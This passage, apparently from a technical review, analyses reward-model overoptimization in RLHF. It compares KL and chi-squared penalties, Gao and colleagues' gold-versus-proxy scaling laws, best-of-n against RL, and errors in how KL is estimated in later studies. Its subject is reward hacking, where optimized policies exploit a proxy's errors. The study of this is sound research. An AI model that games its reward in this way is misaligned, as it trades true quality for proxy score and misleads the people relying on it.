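| KL(π‖π_ref) | log n − (n−1)/n | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | n − 1 − log n | 6.7 | 992 |
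| Chi-squared | n²/(2n−1) − 1 | 4.3 | 499 |

KL(π_ref‖π) is large mostly because of responses that the reference policy generates and best-of-n almost never returns, so it mainly measures how thoroughly selection avoids ordinary and bad responses. Chi-squared, like the usual KL, averages over the responses that the optimized policy produces, but it averages the factor by which their probabilities have increased instead of the logarithm of that factor. For best-of-n alone, the choice of measure changes only the spacing of points along the axis, since all three measures increase with n. The choice matters more when researchers compare different methods or choose a penalty for training.

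### The case for chi-squared

The main argument for chi-squared is that it limits how much worse the proxy can get when the policy moves, without any assumption about tails. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, base their method on this property. If the proxy's error has a root-mean-square size of ε on the reference policy's responses, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

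average error under π ≤ ε·√(1 + χ²)

In the heavy-tailed example above, KL falls from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats as t goes from 1,000 to 1,000,000, while chi-squared rises from about 100,000 to 100 million. A chi-squared penalty would therefore rule out policies that incur almost no KL penalty.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. The safe response has a reference probability of 1/2 and a reward of 1/2. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1/(2n), and their true rewards are 1 and 0. The fourth response has a reward of 0. Neither rare response appears in the training data, so the proxy may swap their rewards. The table shows how often the optimized policy gives the safe response for n = 1,000 when the proxy has swapped them. The figures come from the exact solutions for the two penalties, with chi-squared defined as half its usual value, as in the paper.

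| Penalty strength β | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 87.5% | 99.8% |
| 0.145 | 94.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.072 | 50.0% | 99.6% |
| 0.036 | 0.1% | 99.2% |

With the KL penalty, halving β from 0.145 makes the model give the worthless rare response about half the time, and halving it again makes it do so nearly always. The chi-squared penalty is far less sensitive to β. But a well-chosen KL penalty also does well here, so this example mostly shows how hard the KL penalty is to tune. The paper also gives a more elaborate construction in which no β works for KL. Its proposed training method keeps a KL term alongside the chi-squared one because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, which invalidates the derivation.

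Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared to guarantee a minimum true gain. If proxy and true reward have a correlation of ρ under the reference policy, and gains are measured in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ)·[proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)]

The reason is that the part of the proxy uncorrelated with the true reward has variance 1 − ρ², and the chi-squared divergence limits how far its average can move. The square-root law has no counterpart to this result because it gives the same symmetric wedge for every proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

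The guarantee is conservative, however. For best-of-n with normally distributed proxy rewards and ρ = 0.9, the guaranteed gain in true reward is 0.71 standard deviations at n = 10 and 0.11 at n = 50, and it is negative by n = 100. If proxy and true reward were jointly normal, the actual gain at n = 100 would be 2.26 standard deviations.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the same reasoning to best-of-n. They bound how far it falls short of a good comparison policy. One term of the bound shrinks as n grows, because better responses turn up, and another grows like ε√n, because selection favours the proxy's errors. They prove that for some proxies the shortfall grows at about that rate, so true reward declines at large n. Their alternative method samples from the policy that is optimal under a chi-squared penalty, and its guarantee does not get worse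 with more samples.

### What defenders of KL can answer

The chi-squared bound covers the worst possible errors, so it is loose for ordinary ones. At n = 1,000, it allows the proxy's average error to reach 22ε, while the square-root law limits it to 3.4ε if the error is normal with mean zero. The tests in *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggest that current reward models are closer to the normal-error case.

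The measured advantage of chi-squared over KL on language models is also small. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model with each penalty at its best strength, over five random seeds. The median gold reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The clearer benefit of chi-squared was stability, since reward varied across seeds by 0.07 with chi-squared and 0.27 with KL.

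Huang, Block and colleagues compared their method with best-of-8,192, not with a KL penalty. On grade-school mathematics with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while their method improved it by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n did as well as their method or slightly better. They chose the best penalty strength for their method but kept n fixed, which favours their method.

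The biggest obstacle to using chi-squared in a plot is measuring it. KL adds up over independent tokens, but 1 + χ² multiplies, so 100 tokens with a chi-squared of 0.1 each give a chi-squared of about 13,780 for the whole response. In the Gaussian example from the previous section, a KL of 10 nats corresponds to a chi-squared of about 485 million. Chi-squared is an average over responses, and most of it here comes from responses with log-ratios near 30 nats. Only about one response in 260,000 has a log-ratio that high. A sample of 1,000 responses would measure the KL well but would almost always give far too low an estimate of chi-squared.

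## Experiments that plot gold reward against KL

The square-root law limits how far gold reward can move at a given KL, but it doesn't predict the shape of the rise and fall. Gao and colleagues ran experiments to find that shape, and many later studies use the same kind of plot.

### Where the KL values came from

Their main policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned for two epochs on human demonstrations of following instructions. This fine-tuned model is the reference policy. They optimized against each proxy using best-of-n, with n up to 60,000 in one experiment, and using PPO without a KL penalty. They shifted and rescaled the gold scores so that the reference policy averages 0 and the variance is 1. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

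For best-of-n, the researchers calculated KL with the usual formula. They drew one large set of N responses per prompt and reused it for every n. They ranked the responses by proxy reward and computed how often each would be selected if only n of the N were drawn. The response ranked i-th from the bottom is selected with probability C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold rewards with these weights gives an unbiased estimate of the gold reward for best-of-n. This method saves a great deal of sampling, but neighbouring points on the curve share most of their data, which accounts for some of the curve's smoothness. The right-hand end of the curve is the noisiest because at n = N all the weight falls on one response per prompt.

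For RL, the paper plots the KL over training but doesn't specify how many responses were used to estimate each value or which estimator was used. Schulman had published three estimators, k1, k2 and k3, two years earlier.

### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve to each method, with d = √KL and separate values of α and β. The curves determine the position and height of each peak.

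| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| d at the gold peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/(4β) | β·exp(α/β − 1) |
| d where the gain is back to zero | α/β | exp(α/β) |

To find the peaks, set the slope to zero. The slope of the best-of-n law is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β), and putting that d back into the law gives the height. The slope of the RL law is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. At that point α − β log d equals β, so the height is β times d. (The caption of the paper's plot of predicted maximum gold scores gives the formula α/(2β), which is the position of the best-of-n peak, not its height.)

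The best-of-n curve falls back to its starting gold reward at four times the KL of its peak, and the RL curve does so at e² (about 7.4) times the KL of its peak.

The RL peak is also much more sensitive to the fitted coefficients than the best-of-n peak. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n gold reward peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to an n of about 147. Lowering β by 10% moves the peak to 4.9 nats. For RL with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats, and the same 10% change moves it to 35. If an RL run stops before its gold reward has clearly turned down, the fitted peak is a poor guide to where the real one would be.

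Using the highest measured point instead of a fitted curve has its own bias, because the maximum of many noisy measurements is too high on average. Wang and colleagues simulated gold curves with no real decline and measured the drop from the highest point to the end of training. The average drop was 0.09 standard deviations with the raw maximum and 0.02 when they smoothed the curve first.

Both laws describe averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can differ greatly from them. Gao and colleagues give the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as an example. At n = 10 the selected answer was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it was a sentence about a tornado, with a higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. The highest gold reward, 0.55, came from an answer about a pothole, selected at n = 30,000, the largest n listed.

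### The RL law near zero

The slope of the RL law grows without limit as d approaches zero, because of the −log d term. No real policy can behave this way if the gold rewards are normally distributed. With a variance of 1, the square-root law caps the gain at 1.41d, but the RL law with α = 1 and β = 0.4 exceeds that cap at any KL below 0.13 nats. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the form probably fails near the origin.

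"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tests two replacements for the RL law that have a finite slope at d = 0. The first, d(α − β log(1 + d)), extrapolated substantially worse to high KL. Replacing the 1 with a fitted constant would have added a third parameter. The second, d(α − βd^γ), also has a third parameter, and its best fits to the RL data had small values of γ. When γ is small, this curve is nearly the same as the RL law, since (d^γ − 1)/γ approaches log d as γ goes to zero. When γ = 1, it is the best-of-n law, so the two laws are the ends of one family of curves.

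In the RL law, α is the fitted gold reward at d = 1, or one nat, because log 1 = 0. Gao and colleagues found that a single α worked for every proxy size, so all their fitted RL curves pass through the same point at one nat. Above one nat, curves with a larger β, which belong to smaller proxies, are lower, as expected. Below one nat they are higher, which would mean that a worse proxy gives better results under light optimization, but this is more likely an artefact of the law than a property of reward models.

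### A prediction made in advance

Researchers who try many curves on the same data will usually find one that fits, so it matters how much of the data they had seen when they chose it. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n law using results up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the law predicted the new gold rewards well.

This is the best evidence for either law, though the extension was smaller than the values of n suggest. The law is a function of d, which the data extended from 2.4 to 3.2, an increase of 30%. The law also cannot hold for arbitrarily large d. Under the law, gold reward falls without limit as d grows, but on a fixed prompt, best-of-n eventually always returns the same response, which has a finite gold reward.

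The RL law has had a weaker test. Gao and colleagues refitted it to the low-KL part of each curve and compared the fit with the rest of the curve, but they had chosen the law's form after seeing the complete curves.

Neither law describes the proxy reward well. Proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d at high KL, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n proxy scores poorly because they curved slightly downward. When the researchers fitted the gold-reward forms to proxy scores at low KL and extrapolated, the predictions were too low.

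### What was regular within one method

With the policy and the amount of preference data fixed, the best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For RL, only β had to change with proxy size. Larger proxies had a smaller β with both methods, so their gold reward peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. These trends let the researchers predict the peak for a proxy of a given size. They excluded two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which were barely better than chance and did not follow the trend. More preference data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but the coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size.

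Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients as reflecting two kinds of failure. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent normal noise, some of the optimization would select for noise and β would be zero, as in the jointly normal case of the previous section. They attribute the gap between α and the steeper slope of the proxy reward to this noise, and most of β to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. A commenter on LessWrong doubted that the two causes separate so neatly. Leo Gao, replying as leogao, defended the separation for noise that meets the assumptions of the paper's proof and agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

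The policy's size had little effect on the KL at which gold reward peaked. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, a 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The larger policy had a lower KL after the same number of RL steps, so equal amounts of training don't explain the agreement. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. The researchers list testing only two policy sizes as a limitation.

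### KL penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues repeated one RL experiment with several strengths of KL penalty, and the curves of gold reward against KL overlapped. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a lower KL, but its gold reward there was the same as that of an unpenalized run when it reached that KL. Gao and colleagues describe the penalty's effect on gold reward as equivalent to early stopping.

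At the same KL, penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than unpenalized runs, so they were closer to the tilted policy, but their gold reward was no higher. When a LessWrong commenter asked about this, leogao guessed that it was related to the many more steps a penalized run takes to reach the same KL, but did not have the data to say how far apart the two kinds of policy were.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). On LessWrong, leogao wrote that it had also appeared in other environments, but not always with other hyperparameters, and was less confident in it than in the paper's other results. The claim of equivalence is also based on judging by eye that the curves overlap. PPO further complicates the comparison because its objective already discourages large moves away from a recent version of the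 policy. Gao and colleagues note that this slows the growth of KL from the reference policy, and that they don't know why it seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

### Retraining the proxy between rounds

Developers often collect new preferences partway through RL and train a new proxy on them. Gao and colleagues used their RL law to predict the benefit. Suppose a run covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new proxy, and α and β stay the same. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

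d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining thus adds βd log k to the gold reward. Taken literally, this means enough rounds would produce an arbitrarily large gain, but that result comes from the formula's infinite slope at d = 0, since more rounds mean a smaller d in each. The same calculation with the best-of-n form gives d(α − βd/k), which never exceeds αd. Gao and colleagues expect their result to hold only up to some maximum k.

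Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but for most methods the gains diminished after the third, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. A log k term would produce diminishing gains, but this isn't a clean test of the formula, because their best results came from pooling the preference data of all rounds. Pooling improves the proxy and so violates the assumption of constant coefficients.

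Runs are hard to combine on a KL axis because different random seeds reach a given KL at different steps. Wolf and colleagues therefore sort the measurements from eight seeds into KL buckets and average the gold reward in each. A bucket at high KL contains only the runs that reached that KL, and these may not be typical.

### Training directly on preferences

The laws came from methods that optimize an explicit proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the laws also describe methods without an explicit proxy. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, three loss functions that train the policy on pairs of responses by raising its log-ratio for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The log-ratio serves as an implicit reward. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters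 on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven regularization strengths for each combination of model and loss.

Instead of a gold reward model, they used a win rate, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the one in the dataset. They measured the win rate and the KL on 256 held-out prompts, sampling at temperature 1, so there was no temperature mismatch. They do not give the formula for their KL estimator. With 256 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is up to 3 percentage points, so a small decline after the peak could be noise. But the rise and fall appeared with all three losses, and also when they trained Gemma 2 on a dialogue dataset.

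The RL law fitted the win rates with half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well as the RL law. The comparison is therefore good evidence for using d instead of KL, but it doesn't support including the logarithm. A quadratic in KL starts out proportional to d², which is too flat if the real curve is closer to a straight line in d at first. Aouad and colleagues also leave out the logarithm when they summarize Gao and colleagues' finding as a rise like √K followed by a decline. The laws also start at zero reward, while a win rate does not start at zero, and Rafailov and colleagues don't explain how they adjusted for that.

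Each curve is fitted to policies trained with different strengths of regularization and, in some plots, to checkpoints from partway through training. A single curve can fit them all only if win rate depends mainly on d and not on how the policy reached it, much as in the KL-penalty experiment of Gao and colleagues. The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of policy size. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the larger ones and began to overoptimize almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less, with little or no overoptimization under IPO. But here the policy is also the implicit reward model, so making it larger resembles making the proxy larger, which also reduced overoptimization in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

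### How later studies obtain the KL

A good fit to either law does not show that the KL was estimated correctly. If an estimator doubles every KL, every d grows by a factor of 1.41, and both laws fit exactly as well as before with different values of α and β. The apparent gold peak moves to twice the KL. Readers therefore need to know how the KL was computed, which many papers leave out.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the trends of Gao and colleagues with openly available models. They were more explicit than most other early follow-ups, giving a formula for each KL. Three papers from 2026 cover other settings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* compares proxies using best-of-n, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tracks gold win rates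 during RL, and *Better Call Reward* trains a model for legal reasoning with GRPO, an RL algorithm.

| Study | Method | Axis | Source of the KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Best-of-n | KL, square-root scale | Best-of-n formula |
| | PPO | KL, square-root scale | k2 |
| Wolf and colleagues | PPO in four rounds | KL, in buckets | Setup names no estimator |
| *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* | Direct training on preferences | √KL | Sampled responses, with an error in the printed formula |
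| *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* | Best-of-n, n up to 405 | KL, 0 to 5 nats | Best-of-n formula, as an equality |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | RL | KL every 50 steps, reported with win rate | Description of metrics names no estimator |
| Wang and colleagues | Best-of-n | n | Best-of-n formula, as an upper bound |
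| | RL | √KL | Setup names no estimator |
| *Better Call Reward* | RL | KL at three checkpoints | Training log, marked as approximate |

The best-of-n entries are easy to interpret because the formula can only overestimate the KL. Few studies reach high KL with best-of-n because each additional nat multiplies n by about 2.7. Coste and colleagues reached 8.4 nats by generating and scoring 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 GPU hours.

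Their PPO axis is harder to interpret. They chose k2 because k1 is noisy and can be negative, and they cut most plots off at a KL of 150. k2 overstates the true KL by an amount that depends on whether they applied it to each token or to the whole response, and their formula doesn't specify which. Under the earlier Gaussian approximation, a k2 of 150 corresponds to a true KL of 16 nats if they squared the log-ratio of the whole response. If they squared each token's log-ratio and summed over 256 tokens, their maximum response length, the true KL would be about 121 nats. They warn that the PPO scale differs from the best-of-n scale, partly because of how KL is calculated.

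*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* prints a KL estimator that resembles k3 but has one ratio inverted. It averages log(π/π_ref) + (π/π_ref − 1) over responses from the trained policy, where k3 has π_ref/π in the second term. The second term then averages to the chi-squared divergence instead of zero, so the total is KL plus chi-squared. This may be only a misprint. If the code uses k3, the paper's typical stopping point of √KL ≈ 5.5 corresponds to a KL of about 30 nats. If the code uses the printed formula, the KL there is at most 3.3 nats, because the average of π/π_ref is at least the exponential of the KL.

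In RL, the KL can also grow by a few nats before the first evaluation. In a pilot run by Wang and colleagues, it had already passed 4 nats by then, and they reran the pilot with an evaluation every ten steps. With widely spaced checkpoints, a plot can miss most of the rise in gold reward, where the fitted laws differ most from any curve with a finite slope at zero.

*Better Call Reward*, by contrast, reports a KL that looks too small for the change in accuracy. Between steps 15 and 45, the logged KL rose from 0.0009 to 0.007 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. For a score of 0 or 1, the square-root law limits the change in average accuracy from the reference policy to 2 percentage points at the first KL and 6 at the second. The two checkpoints could then differ by at most 8 points, but accuracy fell by 17. With so few questions, chance could account for part of the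 difference. Decoding that always takes the most likely token could too, since the law applies to sampled responses. But the logged value may well be a mean per token. In that case, 0.007 would amount to about 2 nats over a 300-token response, easily enough to allow such a fall.

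## The same runs plotted on different axes

Changing the horizontal axis of an overoptimization plot moves its points sideways without changing their heights. If the new measure increases whenever the old one does, as when switching from n to KL or from KL to d, the gold peak moves to a new position but keeps its height.

If two experiments need different conversions, however, their peaks can change order. Suppose one best-of-n experiment uses open-ended prompts, on which the best-of-n formula is accurate, and gold reward peaks at n = 150, or 4.0 nats. In a second experiment, half the prompts behave like the fair coin, and gold reward peaks at n = 400. The formula gives 5.0 nats for that peak, but the KL on the coin-like prompts cannot exceed 0.69 nats, so the true average is (5.0 + 0.69)/2, or 2.8 nats. The second experiment therefore peaks later than the first when plotted against n or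 the formula's KL, but earlier when plotted against true KL.

### RL and best-of-n against KL

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, RL needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to bring it down again. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes PPO's KL as much higher than best-of-n's. Beirami and colleagues cite three studies in which best-of-n gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL than KL-regularized RL.

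Best-of-n always draws from the reference policy, while each RL step starts from the policy the previous step produced. That helps explain why KL grows only like log n for best-of-n but grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in the unpenalized RL runs of Gao and colleagues. Steady movement in one direction would produce this quadratic growth. For example, if every step shifted the mean of a normal distribution by the same amount in the same direction, the KL after s steps would be s² times the KL after one. KL would grow only in proportion to s if the steps went in unrelated directions.

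When KL grows quadratically with the number of RL steps, d is proportional to the number of steps, so an RL curve has the same shape plotted against either one. Going from 5 to 20 nats takes twice as many RL steps, while in best-of-n it requires multiplying n by about 3.3 million.

Values of n are not directly comparable even among sampling methods. Beirami and colleagues discuss a blockwise version of best-of-n, which repeatedly picks the best of several continuations instead of the best complete response. It generally reaches similar combinations of reward and KL with n one tenth as large.

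Some pairs of methods differ less than this. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared PPO with another RL algorithm, KLQ, on summarization and dialogue, using a range of KL penalties. The two algorithms produced very similar curves of reward against KL, and the remaining differences looked like noise. But the curves show the score of the reward model the algorithms were optimizing, so we can't tell from them whether gold reward would peak at the same KL for both.

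### Why a nat is not a fixed amount of optimization

In OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law, Hilton and Gao warn that "not all nats are equal". They describe best-of-n as a brute-force approach that uses KL more efficiently than RL at small KL budgets but needs more computation at large ones. In a later paper, Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize.

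One is that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which adds KL and nothing else. The identity behind the square-root law shows how large this addition is. Let π_t be the tilted policy with the same average proxy reward as π on a given prompt. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π_t‖π_ref) + KL(π‖π_t)

The tilted policy reaches that proxy reward at the lowest possible KL, so the last term is the excess. If RL takes 20 nats to reach a proxy reward that tilting reaches at 5, the RL policy is 15 nats away from the tilted policy. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves a related result, that a policy which stays within a KL limit and nearly matches the best reward possible there must be close to the tilted policy. The excess doesn't raise the proxy reward, but it can change the gold reward, which may depend on something that the proxy doesn't measure.

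The other argument is that a very small, well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour while adding little KL divergence, for instance by making a rare response much more common.

Both arguments also apply within a single method. Gao and colleagues still consider KL a good measure there because their trends were regular and their two policy sizes peaked at almost the same KL, but those results may not carry over to other runs. Tang and Munos found that RL with a stronger KL penalty reached the same training reward at a lower KL. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* goes further and states that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL without raising the gold reward.

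These objections apply to KL as a measure of how much optimization has taken place, but KL can still be treated as a quantity to keep low. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, compared algorithms by the reward they achieved at each KL, because a slightly higher reward is not necessarily worth a much higher KL. Its sentiment experiment covered 22 training runs and measured true reward and whole-response KL every 100 steps. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at the same KL, even when PPO trained on the true reward. That comparison is useful to anyone who wants to stay close to the reference policy, even if a nat represents different amounts of optimization in the two algorithms.

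### Proxy reward as the axis

The RL and best-of-n curves of Gao and colleagues look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward than when it is plotted against KL. But early on, RL requires a larger increase in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Later, RL reaches a higher peak gold reward, a difference that changing the horizontal axis cannot remove.

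We should expect some similarity, at least among methods that only select from the reference policy's responses. Best-of-n and tilting reweight those responses by proxy score alone, so responses to a prompt that have the same score keep their relative probabilities. The average gold reward at each proxy score is therefore the same as under the reference policy. If the two methods reach the same average proxy reward on a prompt, their average gold rewards can differ only because their proxy scores are spread differently around that average. Aouad and colleagues found that peak gold reward rose with the amount of preference data in nearly the same way under both methods. RL can also change the mix of responses at a given proxy score, so it can depart further from the common curve.

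Plotting gold reward against proxy reward also provides a baseline. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent normal noise, gold reward would rise with proxy reward in a straight line whose slope is the gold reward's share of the proxy's variance. The slope would be one half if the gold reward and the noise had equal variance. A curve that bends away from this line suggests some other kind of error.

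The main weakness of the proxy-score axis is its arbitrary scale. For example, cubing all the proxy scores would move the peak in gold score along the axis without changing which responses best-of-n selects.

The method researchers use to put several proxies on one scale can change which proxy has the later gold peak. Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy so that its predicted preferences agreed as well as possible with those of the gold model. Aouad and colleagues divided each proxy's scores by their standard deviation. Suppose, for illustration, that the gold reward peaks at 2.4 standard deviations for a weak proxy, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the gold reward, and at 2.0 for a strong proxy, which has a correlation of 0.8. If the scores are jointly normal, Gao and colleagues' rescaling roughly multiplies each standardized score by the proxy's correlation. The peaks then move to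 1.2 and 1.6, so the strong proxy has the later peak.

A proxy score used as the x-axis can also reach its maximum. With a pass-or-fail checker, the average score cannot exceed 1. Once nearly every response passes, the points for later policies cluster at the right-hand edge of the plot, even if gold reward is still falling.

The arbitrary scale of a proxy reward doesn't matter when there is only one proxy. For one baseline method in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the researchers first train with PPO and no KL penalty, then plot gold reward against proxy reward to find the proxy reward beyond which gold reward falls. In later runs, a constraint stops the policy at that value. This method requires some access to the gold reward and assumes that later runs follow the same curve as the first.

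*RePO* (2025) fits an overoptimization law in which d is the reward margin between preferred and rejected responses in a training batch, so calculating d requires no reference policy. The fitted α and β depend on the units of the margin and are not comparable with coefficients from a plot against √KL.

### How far apart two equal peaks can be

Under the laws fitted by Gao and colleagues, two peaks can be almost the same height but very far apart. The table below uses illustrative coefficients and also shows the effect of a 10% higher β.

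| Law | α | β | d at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-n, β 10% higher | 1 | 0.22 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 1.14 |
| RL | 0.4 | 0.12 | 10.3 | 106 | 1.24 |
| RL, β 10% higher | 0.4 | 0.132 | 7.6 | 58 | 1.01 |

Gold reward peaks at 17 times as much KL under RL as under best-of-n, though the RL peak is about 1% lower. On a KL axis, RL therefore seems to allow far more optimization before gold reward falls. Suppose proxy reward rises by 1.2 per unit of d (the square root of KL) under best-of-n and by 0.45 under RL. On a proxy reward axis, the peaks are then at 3.0 for best-of-n and 4.6 for RL, which differ by a factor of only about 1.5.

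For the same reason, a KL limit chosen for one method can be a poor choice for the other. If a developer stopped this RL run at 6.25 nats, where best-of-n peaks, its gold reward would be 0.73, 41% below the run's peak. Best-of-n could not reach 106 nats, where the RL run peaks, in practice, and under the fitted law it would lose its entire gain by 25 nats.

Raising β by 10% moves the RL peak from 106 to about 58 nats, a 45% drop, but lowers its height by only 19%.

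Even with exact coefficients, researchers who measure both sides of a peak can know its height well but its position only roughly, because the curve is nearly flat there. Under the best-of-n law, missing the peak's d by a fraction x lowers the gold reward by a fraction x² of its maximum, so a 10% error in d lowers it by 1%. In the example, gold reward stays within 1% of the maximum from 5.1 to 7.6 nats, or from n = 430 to n = 5,200. To narrow that range, an experimenter would have to detect differences in gold reward of about 0.01 standard deviations. The RL curve stays within 1% of its maximum from 79 to 139 nats.

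### The same ratings by training step and by KL

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) plotted the same gold ratings against both training steps and KL. They trained story-writing policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on fresh pairs of stories. A language model judge served as the proxy, choosing the better story in each pair. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, while others gave only a verdict. A separate judge with 32 billion parameters supplied the gold preferences, which the researchers converted into Elo ratings, a scale on which a difference of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

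When a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge supervised training, the largest policy's gold rating peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy's at around step 320. The two smaller policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps. On a step axis, larger policies seem to overoptimize sooner. But a larger policy may also move farther from its reference in each step, which would bring the peaks closer together on a KL axis. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, however, the larger policy had a lower KL after the same number of steps, so the peaks could instead be farther apart.

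Raychev and colleagues could not settle the matter with the KL values they had. An earlier analysis had smoothed at least some of the values, and they could not fully reconstruct how it had processed the rest. Some values are negative, although the k3 estimator in the training code cannot produce negative values. In some runs the recorded KL sometimes falls during training, so the curve doubles back when plotted against KL. The researchers keep these values for inspection but do not use them to recommend a KL limit.

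Missing KL values also lowered the apparent peak gold rating in a run with a DPO regularization strength of 0.1. The rating reached about 378 at step 260, but that step had no recorded KL. The KL plot therefore omits it, and the highest point shown is 357, at a KL of 0.061.

The value of 0.061 also looks too small to be the KL of whole stories. If the policy started with a rating of zero or below, a rating of 357 means it would beat its starting version at least 89% of the time. Two copies of the same policy would each win half the time, and moving from 50% to 89% requires a KL of at least 0.34 nats, because reducing each comparison to a win or a loss cannot increase the KL. The recorded value may be a mean per token, or the smoothing may have distorted it.

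Raychev and colleagues fitted a separate Elo scale for each judge, so proxy reward would not have been a better common axis for these runs. A rating of 1,808 from one judge could correspond to a much better or much worse policy than the same rating from another. Within one run, proxy reward does show the overoptimization clearly. Between steps 320 and 460, one policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

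Comparing two runs at the same step can also be misleading. One policy had a judge trained for the task, and another had the same kind of judge without that training. At step 450, the policy with the trained judge led by 577 to 414 in gold rating, but ten steps later it trailed by 501 to 542. The gap is clearer at their peaks, where the policy with the trained judge led by 803 to 542. The highest of 47 noisy ratings tends to be too high, but Raychev and colleagues also averaged each run's five highest ratings. In seven of eight matched comparisons between reasoning and verdict-only judges, the verdict-only judge produced the better policy by both measures.

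Two of the six highest-rated configurations had their highest rating at step 460, close to the last recorded evaluation, so their ratings might have continued to rise with more training. For these runs, that rating is only a lower bound on the peak, and the peak's position on any axis is unknown.

### Correcting errors in the KL

An error in KL that depends only on the true KL moves the gold peak along the axis but cannot change which policy in a run is best. An error that depends on something else can also change the order in which two runs appear to peak. In the earlier Gaussian calculations, if two runs both peak at a true KL of 10 nats, spread over 100 tokens in the first run and ten in the second, k2 puts the peaks at 10.5 and 15 nats. If the second run actually peaked at 9 nats, k2 would put its peak at 13.1, so it would appear to peak after the first run when it really peaked before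 it.

The plots of Coste and colleagues show how much this can matter when comparing methods. Their best-of-n results end at 8.4 nats and most of their PPO runs stay below 150 nats, which suggests that PPO moved the policy up to 18 times as far as best-of-n did. It is unclear how they applied k2 to the PPO runs, so the true ratio could be 14, or it could be below 2.

In the main best-of-n result of Coste and colleagues, selecting with an ensemble of five proxies instead of a single one raised the final gold reward by up to about 30%, or about 75% when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. These figures compare gold rewards at the same n, 12,500, so they do not depend on whether the horizontal axis is KL. The fits of Aouad and colleagues do not depend on it either, because they use only the heights of the peaks.

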